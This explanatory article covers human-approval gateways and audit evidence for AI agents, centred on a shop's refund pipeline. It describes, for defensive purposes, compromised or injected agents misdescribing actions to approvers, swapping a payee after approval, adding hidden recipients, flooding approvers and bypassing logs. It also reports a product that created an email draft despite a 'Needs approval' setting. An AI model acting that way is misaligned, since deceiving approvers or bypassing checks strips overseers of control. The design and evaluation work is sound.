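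### Agent Step-Up: from a call to a signature

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU), an open-source gateway that applies both halves of their test. "Step-up" means asking for extra authentication only when an action is risky. They don't consider the cryptography new, and a Microsoft design already ties approvals to actions in much the same way. If the returns plugin proposed Anna's refund, ASU would work as follows.

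1. The gateway standardises the call into a descriptor, Δ, and computes a digest of it:

```
Δ = { tool:      refund            class:   pay
      order:     7315              amount:  480.00 EUR
      recipient: card ending 4417
      requester: Anna, through the returns plugin
      issued:    14:02             expires: 14:32 }

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)) = 5e90…
```

2. The policy requires approval, so the gateway stores Δ and gives the plugin nothing but an identifier for the pending request.
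3. The supervisor opens the approval page on her phone. The gateway serves the page directly and draws the card from Δ.
4. She approves with a passkey, a signing key that her phone holds. The phone signs a challenge that commits to h.
5. When the plugin returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored Δ.

JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, always writes the same data the same way, with a fixed order of fields and a fixed format for numbers. SHA-256 turns the result into a 256-bit digest. The design assumes that nobody can find two different descriptors with the same digest. The agent may send an explanation with its call, but the explanation is never part of Δ.

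The challenge contains more than h:

```
c = SHA-256(JCS({ tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest }))
```

The nonce is a random value that the gateway uses only once, so nobody can reuse an old signature to approve a new request. The last field is empty unless the supervisor also grants permission for similar actions. The gateway keeps the signed approval as a receipt.

For this refund, the card might look like this:

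```
PAY €480.00 to card ending 4417
Order:         7315
Requested by:  Anna, through the returns plugin
Expires:       14:32
▸ Agent's explanation (untrusted)
```

The title lists every recipient, so none appears only further down. The gateway makes invisible characters visible, warns when it shortens a long value, and separates argument names chosen by the agent from its own labels. It also flags any command that contains program code. The agent's explanation stays collapsed until the approver opens it.

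### Changing the payee after approval

Cards expire, so suppose the shop lets supervisors approve refunds to a different card. The supervisor has approved the refund to the card ending 4417. The plugin then returns with the right approval identifier but a different card:

```
approved:     €480.00, order 7315, card ending 4417    h  = 5e90…
resubmitted:  €480.00, order 7315, card ending 9023    h′ = b27c…

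h′ ≠ h  →  refused: effect mismatch, nothing paid
```

The gateway responds the same way whether the change was an attack or a customer's late request. If the plugin sends only the identifier, the gateway runs the stored descriptor, and the money goes to the card ending 4417. A second attempt with the same identifier fails because the approval has already been used. To pay the other card, the plugin has to make a new proposal, and the supervisor will see the new number.

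The comparison only works for values that the descriptor specifies exactly. ASU resolves symbolic links in file paths only if the software that performs the action runs on the gateway's machine. If it runs elsewhere, the path in Δ could stay the same while the file it points to changes.

### The seven properties

Kodathala and colleagues break their test down into seven properties:

| Property | What it requires | A design that lacks it |
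|---|---|---|
| P1. Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval | A "yes" in the agent's chat |
| P2. Effect binding | If Δ′ runs under an approval, h(Δ′) equals the approved digest, and the signature commits to that digest | Approval of a whole session |
| P3. Freshness and single use | The approval has a nonce and an expiry, and causes at most one execution | An approval that works again after a restart |
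| P4. Trusted rendering | Platform code computes the card from Δ, except for one box marked as the agent's text, and different descriptors give different cards | A card that the agent wrote |
| P5. Non-repudiation | Anyone with the approver's public key can verify that the approver's device signed h | An unsigned "approved" in a database |
| P6. Scope integrity | A standing grant covers only actions that match every approved argument, except fields it frees within a limit, for a set number of uses and until it expires | "Always allow payments" |
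| P7. Flood resistance | An agent can't win approval by asking many times | An unlimited queue of requests |

P5 proves less than its name suggests. The signature shows that the supervisor's phone signed this refund, not that she read the card.

In an audit of ten agent runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues could measure effect binding, or whether the approved action is the one that runs, in eight approval functions. Those in the OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK kept the approved action fixed. The one in Google's Agent Development Kit did too, unless someone could write to its session store. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, the action could change between approval and execution because the runtime didn't compare the two. Storing the approved call and running only that copy would fix this.

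None of the seven runtimes whose flood resistance could be measured limited the number of pending requests. Based on a reading of the interfaces, no runtime in the audit produces an approval that an outsider could verify. The audit covers each runtime's documented functions, and a careful developer can add the missing parts, but many developers will assume that the built-in pause is enough.

### What the Tamarin proofs assume

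Tamarin is a program for proving properties of security protocols over an unlimited number of sessions. Kodathala and colleagues modelled the agent as an attacker who chooses every call and can send any message to the gateway. Tamarin then proved effect binding, single use and non-repudiation for ASU, and the limits on standing grants. Single use holds without any special assumption. Others depend on one or more of these:

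| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The approver decides from the trusted part of the card | The approver believes an explanation about a payment of 5 and signs one of 500 |
| Only the device's owner can register the first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own calls |
| The approval page shows the card that matches the challenge | The approver sees one action while the phone signs another |

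Kodathala and colleagues also removed each assumption in turn, and each time Tamarin found the attack listed in the right-hand column. The first assumption depends on the supervisor. The second is the easiest to satisfy, because ASU requires a one-time token for registration and delivers it outside the agent's channels. The third is necessary because a phone's passkey software signs the challenge without displaying it, so the supervisor has to trust the page.

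The model leaves out expiry times and the free text that a standing grant may allow. It also assumes that nobody has compromised the phone and that every effect passes through the gateway, so ASU needs the closed graph as much as any other checkpoint does.

### What binding and rendering each prevented

In tests published in October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with weaker designs in 27,108 scripted trials and in 609 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, each pairing a user's task with an injected one. They counted an attack as successful only if the simulated service had carried it out, whatever the agent reported. No people took part, and software played the approver with assumed error rates.

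In scripted trials, binding approval to the exact action worked as designed. Four kinds of attack that change or reuse an action after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, but never with ASU.

Rendering matters when the agent lies before the approval. In the AgentDojo test, the agent described the user's real task while requesting the injected one. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

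| Simulated approver | Card written by the agent | ASU's card | ASU's card without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the displayed action with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The main result, the fall from 54% to 3%, assumes an approver who compares the action with the task and never overlooks a difference, which Kodathala and colleagues treat as an upper bound on human performance. The remaining 3% came from actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The 609 combinations use only 26 different injected tasks, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from 42% to 65% for the first figure and from 0% to 11% for the second.

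The second row is a good reason to leave the agent's explanation off the card, because an approver who trusts the explanation gets no benefit from the accurate text beside it.

Showing too little is also risky. Some classic payment devices display only the payee and the amount, which is all that dynamic linking requires. Kodathala and colleagues tested this kind of short display with a simulated approver who reads the main fields and sometimes misses a difference. When the agent described its actions truthfully, 20% of attacks succeeded with the short display, compared with 6% with the full card. An injected email can cause harm through its text or an extra recipient, and the short display showed neither.

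### Fifteen language models as approvers

Some platforms let a language model answer approval requests, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 current models from nine vendors. Each model received the user's original request and one proposed action, and had to approve or deny the action. The test cases were 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious.

In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a blind copy to an outside address and didn't mention it. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description but refused it when they read the trusted card.

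Overall, the models caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the card, and every model did better with the card. The test's design partly explains the low figure, since a description that omits the extra recipient gives the model nothing to catch. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of accurate information than for the models' judgement. With the card, the models did worst when the agent had replaced a value with a plausible alternative, catching 88% of those attacks.

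The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, and none when shown the description. The researchers had filled message bodies with placeholders, and the models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. Real cards will also have oddities, though, and a reviewer who sees more details will find more to object to.

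Removing the agent's explanation made almost no difference to these models, but it did affect the simulated approver who believed the explanation. We can't tell from this test whether a tired supervisor would behave more like the models or the simulated approver.

### Whether the phone is worth it

ASU sends its approval request to a second device. Kodathala and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that shows the same approval card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. The two versions had identical results in the AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed only because the simpler version offered no standing grants.

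Using a phone as a second device therefore brought no measurable gain, but none of the tests compromised the machine's display, which is the danger a phone protects against. A shop whose plugins run under the user's own account should assume that they could interfere with a confirmation window on that machine. A phone is also useful if the shop may later have to prove an approval to someone else. A one-person business with well-isolated plugins could reasonably do without one.

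### Approving a consequence, whatever the tool

Tying an approval to the exact action only helps if the platform asks for approval. An approval rule that names only `send_email` misses invitations sent by the calendar plugin. Tallam instead ties approval to capabilities, so a single capability, transmit-external, covers both tools. Scheduling a meeting with an outside participant requires this capability because the invitation sends the meeting's details outside the company.

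The capability determines whether the platform requests approval, and should be broad enough to include every tool with the same consequence. An approval covers only what the descriptor specifies, so the descriptor should be as narrow as possible. If the supervisor approved the capability instead, approving a meeting invitation would also let the agent email the customer list.

Someone other than the plugin's author has to record which capabilities each tool needs, for the same reason that an author's own risk labels aren't enough. The capabilities also depend on the arguments, since scheduling a meeting with a colleague doesn't need transmit-external. If a tool has no declared list of arguments, ASU always requires approval and marks the tool on the card. This will annoy anyone who installs a new plugin, but it gives the operator a reason to describe the tool properly.

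### Standing grants and expiry

Approving the same payment ten times a day makes little sense. ASU's card has an "allow similar" option, and the gateway builds the resulting grant from the descriptor that the person has just approved. For a courier who charges the shop for each collection, a grant might look like this:

```
action:   pay
payee:    courier's account        fixed
amount:   up to €40.00             free, within the limit
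uses:     at most 10, and €250.00 in total
expires:  today, 18:00
```

Each ASU grant applies to one session and one tool, and the recipient, account, file path and web address can never vary under it. Such a grant wouldn't help with customer refunds, because nearly every refund goes to a different card.

Payment law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission requires strong authentication when a customer creates or changes a list of trusted payees, or sets up a recurring payment with a fixed payee and amount. The bank may then skip it for later payments. It may also skip it for remote payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the payments since the last authentication stay within 100 euros in total or five in number. ASU's default policy similarly requires a new prompt to the user after five effects or 200 dollars within ten minutes, and no grant can substitute for the user's answer.

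A careless approval does more harm when it creates a grant, because the approval also covers later uses. In the scripted trials, one attack tried to extend a grant to a new recipient. The simulated approver who approves 30% of requests without reading them let this attack through 30% of the time without grants and 70% of the time with them. For the simulated approver who reads the main fields, grants reduced the rate from 20% to zero. Creating a grant should probably take more effort than approving a single action.

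*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible kind of grant. Its software, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its MCP servers and classifies each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs something. A call goes ahead without a prompt only if it stays within an earlier grant in all four respects. For example, if a user has allowed searches in a sales folder, a search of the whole home folder prompts the user again, and the user can choose how far to widen the grant.

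ConLeash's grants don't expire, because its rule language can't express a condition such as "for today". That is a serious omission for permissions that people forget about. Tallam gives every delegation its own lifetime and counts only permissions that haven't expired. A single approval needs an expiry too. Approval for the refund has to remain valid long enough for the plugin to come back, but by next week the customer may have returned the machine for a replacement.

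### Actions that trigger other actions

An approval covers what its descriptor contains, but the approved action may trigger others. If a follow-on action comes back through the pipeline, it is a new proposal with a new descriptor, and the policy determines whether it needs its own approval. This happens, for example, when a refund prompts the agent to cancel the machine's warranty.

Follow-on actions in somebody else's system are harder to handle. A payment service may email the customer as soon as it pays a refund, and that email doesn't pass through the shop's pipeline. The operator should list such known consequences with the tool, so that the gateway can show "also emails the customer" on the card and count the action as an outside transmission.

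Some actions, such as a change to a scheduled script, have consequences that nobody can list. The approver should see the whole change, and the script's effects should still have to pass the checkpoint when it runs.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. An agent might read a confidential file, compress it, and email the archive, with a valid grant for each step. Like Tether, ConLeash carries the file's "sensitive" label over to the archive. If the user has forbidden sending such files outside, ConLeash blocks the email even if a grant allows it.

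### People, fixed rules and automated reviewers

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They sorted both by how they detect a forbidden action. A system can appear in more than one row:

| Who or what checks the action | Research systems, of 21 | Commercial agents, of 5 |
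|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software with fixed rules | 12 | 1 |
| The user, at the time | 3 | 4 |
| An AI reviewer | 3 | 2 |
| Checking code that an AI wrote | 4 | 0 |

Researchers prefer fixed rules, while companies mostly ask the user. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, however persuasive the explanation for an action, but somebody has to write them. Michael and Roesner examined 21 systems and found none that combined easy setup, formally stated policies and predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

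The commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions, but they had some gaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept its access to a folder whenever the user reopened an old session. In Claude's chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had approved it. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but anyone who chose that setting would expect to decide for themselves. Codex's automated reviewer had a separate switch and was off by default. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings.

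These products are closed, so the researchers could observe their behavior but not the logic behind it, and the products may have changed since. Automated review has spread. Kodathala and colleagues cite an Anthropic announcement that it is now the default in Claude Code.

How well such a reviewer performs depends on what it has to judge. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions with 1,435 tool calls, 291 of which went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291, Claude Code's Auto mode stopped six, and an ordinary "always allow" caught none. But Li and colleagues labelled the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, and Auto mode is designed to recognise dangerous actions, not to track what the user agreed to. Auto mode did far better in the Tether test, where it had to recognise danger.

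An automated reviewer is therefore a reasonable extra check for danger but a poor substitute for consent. The shop could let one refuse a refund or pass it to a person, but not give an approval that the policy reserves for a supervisor. Microsoft's design similarly doesn't accept a language model's output as a human approval. Fixed rules are better than an automated reviewer or a person for limits that the shop can state exactly, such as never refunding more than the customer paid. People are most useful for decisions that depend on facts outside the system, such as whether a customer's complaint is plausible.

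### Approval fatigue

The most serious objection to tying approvals to exact actions is that people stop reading the prompts, and the tie doesn't help if the supervisor would have approved anything. Li and colleagues asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before a study. Only three said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. The participants were recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn and can't represent all users, but the finding agrees with earlier research that Michael and Roesner cite, in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too much.

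A compromised agent can exploit this by asking repeatedly. If an approver wrongly accepts each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n requests is

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

p = 5%:     n = 30 → 79%      n = 3 → 14%
p = 20%:    n = 30 → 99.9%    n = 3 → 49%
```

ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the requester out after three denials, which keeps n small. In the scripted trials, flooding always succeeded without such limits and still succeeded 45–60% of the time with them. This is close to what the formula gives for an error rate p of 20%, which the simulation assumes for a small change in an email address. To do much better, the shop has to reduce p, which limits on requests can't do.

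The obvious response is to ask for approval less often. If the shop makes 400 refunds a day and a supervisor spends 30 seconds on each request, approving them all takes her 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only the 20 refunds above the 200-euro threshold need approval, it takes 10 minutes, and she has a fair chance of reading each request.

Asking for approval less often also lets more actions through unreviewed. Kodathala and colleagues simulated ten-task sessions in which each approval prompt made careless approval of the next one more likely. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval and in 62% when none did. Requiring approval only for amounts and new payees gave 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so an operator can't use these figures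 to decide where to set a threshold.

Scoped grants are a more promising response, and there is some evidence from a user study. In Li and colleagues' study, 16 participants used ConLeash for some tasks and ordinary prompts for others. They chose "always allow" for 46% of decisions with ConLeash and 13% with ordinary prompts, but each of ConLeash's grants had a limited scope. Earlier grants covered 42% of calls, so those calls needed no prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. The study was too small and short to show whether people would still read the remaining prompts after months of use. ConLeash also uses a language model to classify each call. This took almost five seconds per call in the tests and sometimes caused unnecessary prompts.

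Related actions can share one approval. Payment law allows this for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total and to the named payees. After a product recall, the shop could put 30 identical refunds on one approval card, with a descriptor that lists every order, amount and recipient. If a plugin adds a 31st refund after the supervisor approves, the digest changes and the gateway refuses the batch.

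The shop can also measure p by occasionally sending the supervisor a test request with an obvious mistake, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist. The pipeline would never pay out on a test request. If she approves one test in five, the shop needs to send her fewer requests or make the card clearer before it relies on her approval for larger refunds.

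## Evidence records that are written for every effect

The supervisor's signature shows that a 480-euro refund for order 7315 was approved on her phone. It doesn't show whether the payment service paid the refund, which policy applied, or whether another refund went out without approval. Someone who trusts neither the agent nor the shop may ask these questions months later. The answers have to be in the evidence record, a protected entry stating what was proposed, decided, approved and done.

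### Who writes the record, and when

The returns plugin could keep its own log, but that log would show only what the plugin requested, not which rule the pipeline applied or what the supervisor approved. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) classes logs that a component writes about itself as self-reporting, which is useful but can't show that nothing is missing. A generated page could record even less, because its script handles only the click.

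The pipeline should write the record because it handles every stage and holds the only credential that can be used to make payments. Kainan and Hershman (2026) add in *Agentic process evidence* that the log store and the signing key must be out of reach of any tool the agent can call.

The pipeline writes one entry before it acts and one after. With only the later entry, a crash in between would leave a payment that the shop has no record of. With only the earlier one, the shop would know what the pipeline was about to do but not whether it happened. What a crash leaves behind depends on when it occurs:

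| The pipeline stops | Shop's records | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing the intention | Nothing | No refund |
| After the intention, before sending the request | Intention only | No refund |
| After sending the request, before writing the outcome | Intention only | Probably a refund |
| After writing the outcome | Intention and outcome | Refund |

The shop's records look the same in both middle cases, so only the payment service's records can show whether the refund was made. After a restart, the pipeline handles these cases like any unanswered request. It looks up the refund and, if needed, retries the request with the same idempotency key. If the lookup finds a refund, the outcome entry notes that the result came from the lookup. Services keep these keys for a limited time, so after a long outage a person should review the case before any retry.

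This works only if the intention is on disk before the request leaves. Operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, so a power cut can erase an entry that the program has treated as saved. The pipeline therefore has to wait until the storage confirms the write before it sends the request.

Refused actions need log entries too. In an example from *Auditable Agents*, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or a successful attempt to get around the policy.

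### The two entries for order 7315

For Anna's refund, proposed through the returns plugin, the entries might look like this:

```
entry:      20418, intention
time:       14:11:06, pipeline's clock
action:     refund €480.00, order 7315, to card ending 4417
digest:     5e90…
requester:  Anna, through returns plugin 1.2 (code digest 83fa…)
sources:    order 7315, customer's email
policy:     refund rules, version 12: ask a supervisor
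approval:   supervisor's signature on 5e90…, 14:09
key:        7315-a
previous:   hash of entry 20417

entry:      20419, outcome
time:       14:11:08, pipeline's clock
intention:  20418
result:     paid, payment service's reference 88213
previous:   hash of entry 20418
```

Brömme also includes the policy's version in the minimum record, so a reviewer can apply the rule that was in force at the time. If the shop lowers its approval threshold from 200 to 100 euros in June, an unapproved refund of 150 euros in May shouldn't look like a violation.

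The record includes the plugin's code digest so that, if somebody finds a fault in version 1.2, the shop can list every refund that version proposed. Kainan and Hershman want the same kind of lookup for software, from a compromised tool or model to the sessions that used it, and then to the code those sessions produced.

### Five questions for an auditor

*Auditable Agents* starts from the verdict an auditor has to reach and works out what a record must contain to support it. The verdict has five parts:

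```
V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)
```

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is "comply" or "violate", r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the evidence. Each part requires one property of the record:

| Property | Auditor's question | Main measure | Where the refund's entries answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions on record, and share of the needed fields in each | Action, result |
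| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases on record, including retries and approvals | Intention, outcome, any earlier refusals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can settle | Amount, policy, approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain | Requester |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | A scale from no protection to signed entries | Previous hash, plus signatures |

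Each property can fail while the others hold. For example, a log that records every database call without its arguments covers every action, but an auditor cannot use it to reconstruct any of them.

A system counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on every measure, but its operator chooses the thresholds. Two companies could both describe their agents as auditable even if their logs are very different, so the thresholds are the first thing to ask for.

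If a log contains no approval phase, the paper's measure of lifecycle coverage also can't show whether nobody was asked or the system failed to record the answer. The paper suggests explicit markers for the start and end of each phase but leaves the problem open. The intention and outcome entries are such markers for the payment itself.

### One missing field

*Auditable Agents* proves a short proposition about what a log must contain. Let π be a policy that software can check, Fπ the set of fields the check requires, and Sπ the recorded steps that could supply them. There must be at least one such step. For a record L:

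```
if some field f in Fπ is missing from every step in Sπ,
then π(L) = ⊥        (the record cannot settle the question)
```

Suppose the shop's developers forgot the approval field, and an auditor checks three refunds against the 200-euro approval rule:

| Refund | What actually happened | Verdict with the approval field | Verdict without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €480 | Supervisor approved | Comply | Undecidable |
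| €310 | Nobody approved | Violate | Undecidable |
| €50 | No approval needed | Comply | Comply |

The last row is slightly less strict than the proposition, which treats a required field as necessary in every case. An auditor can clear the 50-euro refund from the amount alone. But the refunds the auditor still can't decide are the ones the rule exists for, and adding more entries in the same format wouldn't make them decidable.

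An auditor can't assume that the 310-euro refund was approved because the pipeline requires approval before paying, since the audit is supposed to test whether the pipeline enforces that rule. The pipeline should also write "approval: none" when there was no approval, because an empty field could mean either that nobody approved or that the software failed to save the approval.

Before it builds anything, a shop can use the proposition by listing its rules, noting the fields each rule needs, and checking that the entries contain all those fields.

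### From the argument to measurements

*Auditable Agents* supports its position with three separate studies. None of them measures the five properties in a complete system.

The 617 security findings come from Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for risky patterns without running it. The six projects were OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit rated 269 findings critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. The paper plausibly argues that a project with such gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. But the findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, several of the projects are research code, and a project could have many of these flaws and still keep a good log.

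The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, a firewall that checks tool calls before they run, writes signed and chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. These delays are small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The paper lists extraction, a network round trip, classification and policy evaluation as components of the 8.3 milliseconds, but not waiting for an entry to reach disk, so a pipeline that saves each intention before acting could be somewhat slower. Aegis recorded which component made each call but not always the full chain of delegation behind it.

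The remaining experiments tested whether information could be recovered after the logs were gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who has the keys slides a window over the finished text and looks for the points where the statistical pattern changes from one agent's to another's. In tests with four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (the units of text a model produces) to the right agent.

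When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5–24.5%, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. These results are hard to interpret because random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time on a simple measure, but the other methods scored well below that, which suggests that the study used a stricter measure.

This kind of recovery would be of little use to the shop. It can suggest which agent wrote a sentence in a report, but not whether anybody paid a refund, and *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that the method can't check policies or repair altered records. It also has to be running before the agents write the text. If the shop loses its refund log, it would do better to ask the payment service for a list of refunds.

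### Making alterations visible

Records also have to be protected from people who have a reason to change them. Suppose an administrator at the shop wants to change the refund in entry 20418 from 480 euros to 48. Each of the following protections makes that harder.

1. **Append-only storage** accepts new entries and rejects changes and deletions. It stops a plugin or a faulty script from altering the entry. An administrator who controls the storage can turn the restriction off, make the change and turn it on again, and nothing in the entries would reveal this.

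2. **A hash chain** links each entry to the one before it:

```
hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)        (‖ joins the two)
```

If the administrator changes entry 20418, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 20419. But calculating a hash requires no secret, so the administrator can also recalculate the hashes in every later entry. The chain then looks intact again, unless somebody else kept one of the old hashes.

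3. **Signatures** prevent the recalculation. The pipeline signs each entry with a private key that the administrator doesn't have, and anyone with the public key can check the result without relying on the shop's systems. The administrator can still delete the most recent entries, because those that remain are correctly linked and signed. Somebody who steals the key can rewrite everything.

4. **An outside witness** protects against both of these. Every hour, the pipeline sends its latest hash to an organisation that the shop doesn't control, such as a time-stamping service, and gets back a signed statement of the hash and the time. If anyone later alters or removes an entry from before 15:00, the records no longer lead to the hash that the witness signed at 15:00. Entries written since the last statement remain exposed, and the statement is useless if nobody ever compares it with the records.

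The witness receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about the refunds. The pipeline can also combine a batch of entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. The shop can prove that one refund's entry belongs to a batch of 1,000 by showing about ten hashes, without revealing the other 999 entries. According to Brömme, batching reduces cost and exposes less information, but outsiders can't date each entry as precisely.

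Brömme's model, a draft of September 2026, matches each mechanism with the claim it supports and the claims it doesn't. Applied to the refund, the most relevant ones are:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A matching hash | This is the entry the pipeline committed to | Whether the entry was true |
| A signature | A particular key signed the entry | Whether the signer was honest |
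| The witness's statement | The hash existed by 15:00 | Exactly when the refund happened |
| A recorded approval | Somebody approved this refund under this policy version | Whether she understood what she approved |
| References to earlier entries | The order the pipeline declared | Whether one event caused another |
| The entry's existence | The action went through the logging path | Whether other actions went around it |

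The model is conceptual, and Brömme does not test it on a running system. It is useful mostly because anyone applying it has to say what someone could verify before calling a log "verifiable."

### Twelve refunds without a record

Operators can use a hash chain to detect altered entries, but to find events that nobody recorded, they have to compare their records with a list from another source.

Suppose the payment provider lists 10,000 refunds for October, and the shop has matching records for 9,988. All 9,988 may have valid hashes, signatures and time stamps, but 12 refunds are unexplained. Brömme expresses this as a coverage ratio, where N is the number of events that should have a record and M is the number that do:

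```
C = M / N = 9,988 / 10,000 = 99.88%
```

N has to come from an independent source. If the shop counted the expected refunds from its own records, the 12 would be missing from both numbers and C would be 100%.

The shop should match individual refunds by their keys, because totals can agree by accident. If twelve payments had no record and twelve records had no payment, both totals would still be 10,000.

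An unexplained refund isn't necessarily an attack. Suppose the shop finds that an accountant made seven of them on the provider's website, and that the two systems recorded another three in different months because they happened around midnight at the end of the month. The accountant's refunds show that a person can get around the pipeline, which may or may not be acceptable. The last two need an investigation, starting with the credential that the provider logged for each. They could point to a way around the pipeline that the shop's test plugin never tried.

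Different effects need different outside lists. The mail server logs sent messages, the courier's invoice lists postage labels, and a network proxy can show which servers received data. Some disclosures don't look unusual on any of these lists. For example, if the returns plugin hides a purchase history in a delivery note, the courier's invoice shows an ordinary label.

### What a clean sample can rule out

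When comparing everything is impractical, for example because an employee has to open each sent email to see what it disclosed, the shop can check a random sample. It should draw the sample from the mail server's list, because a sample of records can't include a message that has no record.

If a fraction p of all messages has no record, the chance that n random messages all have one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p with 95% confidence:

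```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05   →   p ≈ 3/n

n = 300:  p is at most about 1%
```

If a sample of 300 from 10,000 messages turns up no missing records, about 100 of the 10,000 could still lack one. In the refund example, where 12 of 10,000 records were missing, a sample of 300 would include none of the 12 about 70% of the time. Where both systems can export a list, comparing the full lists takes less work than checking a sample large enough to be convincing.

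The 3/n bound applies only to accidental gaps. It assumes that every message was equally likely to be checked and, if the shop relies on it next month, that next month's gaps will be like this month's. An adversary breaks both assumptions. They can wait until the second week if they know that the audit covers the first week of each month, or leave the sampled messages alone if they learn which ones those are.

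Even a perfectly unpredictable sample can bound only how often records are missing, not how much harm the gaps do. An attacker may need to hide only one email, if it contains the whole customer list. To defend against an attacker, the shop has to close the routes around the pipeline and use the comparison to check whether they are closed.

### Evidence collected through hooks

In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate that connects to three existing agent platforms (DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw) without changing their code. Adapters use hooks and other event sources to observe what the agent does. They pass the observations to a separate program, which stores them and builds a graph of what each action read, wrote or led to.

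AGATE's control over calls depends on the platform. In the tests, it could stop a call in DeepSeek Harness but only recorded its findings in OpenCode. It also stores evidence separately from its decisions, so a call can go ahead before the evidence about it is safely stored.

Zhang and colleagues ran 63 scenarios twice on each of two platforms, 252 runs in all, and rebuilt the graph from the saved events. The rebuilt graph matched the original for every scenario on both platforms. This shows that AGATE reliably reproduces what it collected, but not that it collected everything. For 53 of the scenarios, the researchers had listed the stages they expected to find. AGATE had events for 334 of the 376 stages (89%) on one platform and 328 (87%) on the other. Some stages were missing for good reasons, such as a refusal that ended the run early, and others because AGATE couldn't capture the network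 traffic or the fixtures involved.

A separate audit on OpenClaw compared AGATE's records with the platform's own ledger and found all 37 runs and all 37 tool calls in both. Even if those had been a random sample, the 3/n bound would rule out only miss rates above about 8%. Because the platform produces the ledger, actions that bypass the platform would be missing from both records.

In the OpenClaw deployment, one effect occurred about 25 seconds after its tool had finished, and AGATE had no event for it. A hook that runs when a tool returns can't detect what a background process does later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a silent bypass may leave neither a record nor a visible gap.

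Like Agenra, AGATE uses up an approval before the tool runs, so a used approval in its records doesn't prove that the action was completed.

### Blocking a release when evidence is missing

Kainan and Hershman approach missing evidence from the other end. Their design is mainly for software, where there is usually a delay between an agent's work and its release. It works as follows:

1. A collector saves a log of each agent session and uploads it to a registry outside the agent's reach.
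2. When the work ends in a commit (a saved change to the code), the collector signs a statement. The statement names the commit and cites the log of every captured session by its SHA-256 digest, along with the models, the tools and the accountable owner.
3. Before release, a gate fetches the statement. It checks who signed it, that it names the commit about to ship, and that every cited log still matches its digest.
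4. If the statement is missing or any check fails, the gate blocks the release.

On GitHub, a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as passed, so the evidence check has to report a failure when it finds no evidence. Otherwise, commits without evidence would pass the check meant to block them.

This is a better response to missing evidence than leaving a gap in a graph that somebody may notice later, but it can't detect an incomplete record. If three sessions changed the code and the collector captured two, the signed statement cites two valid logs and the gate lets the commit through. Kainan and Hershman say that a signature doesn't show that the collector reported every session. They work for JFrog, which sells software registries, and they report no results from using the components they describe.

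The gate also comes too late for effects that happen during the session. If a coding agent emails a customer while it works, blocking the commit doesn't recall the email. A refund has no release step, since the payment is the effect, so the equivalent of the gate is for the pipeline to block the payment when it can't save the intention. A platform that pays customers and ships code could reasonably use both.

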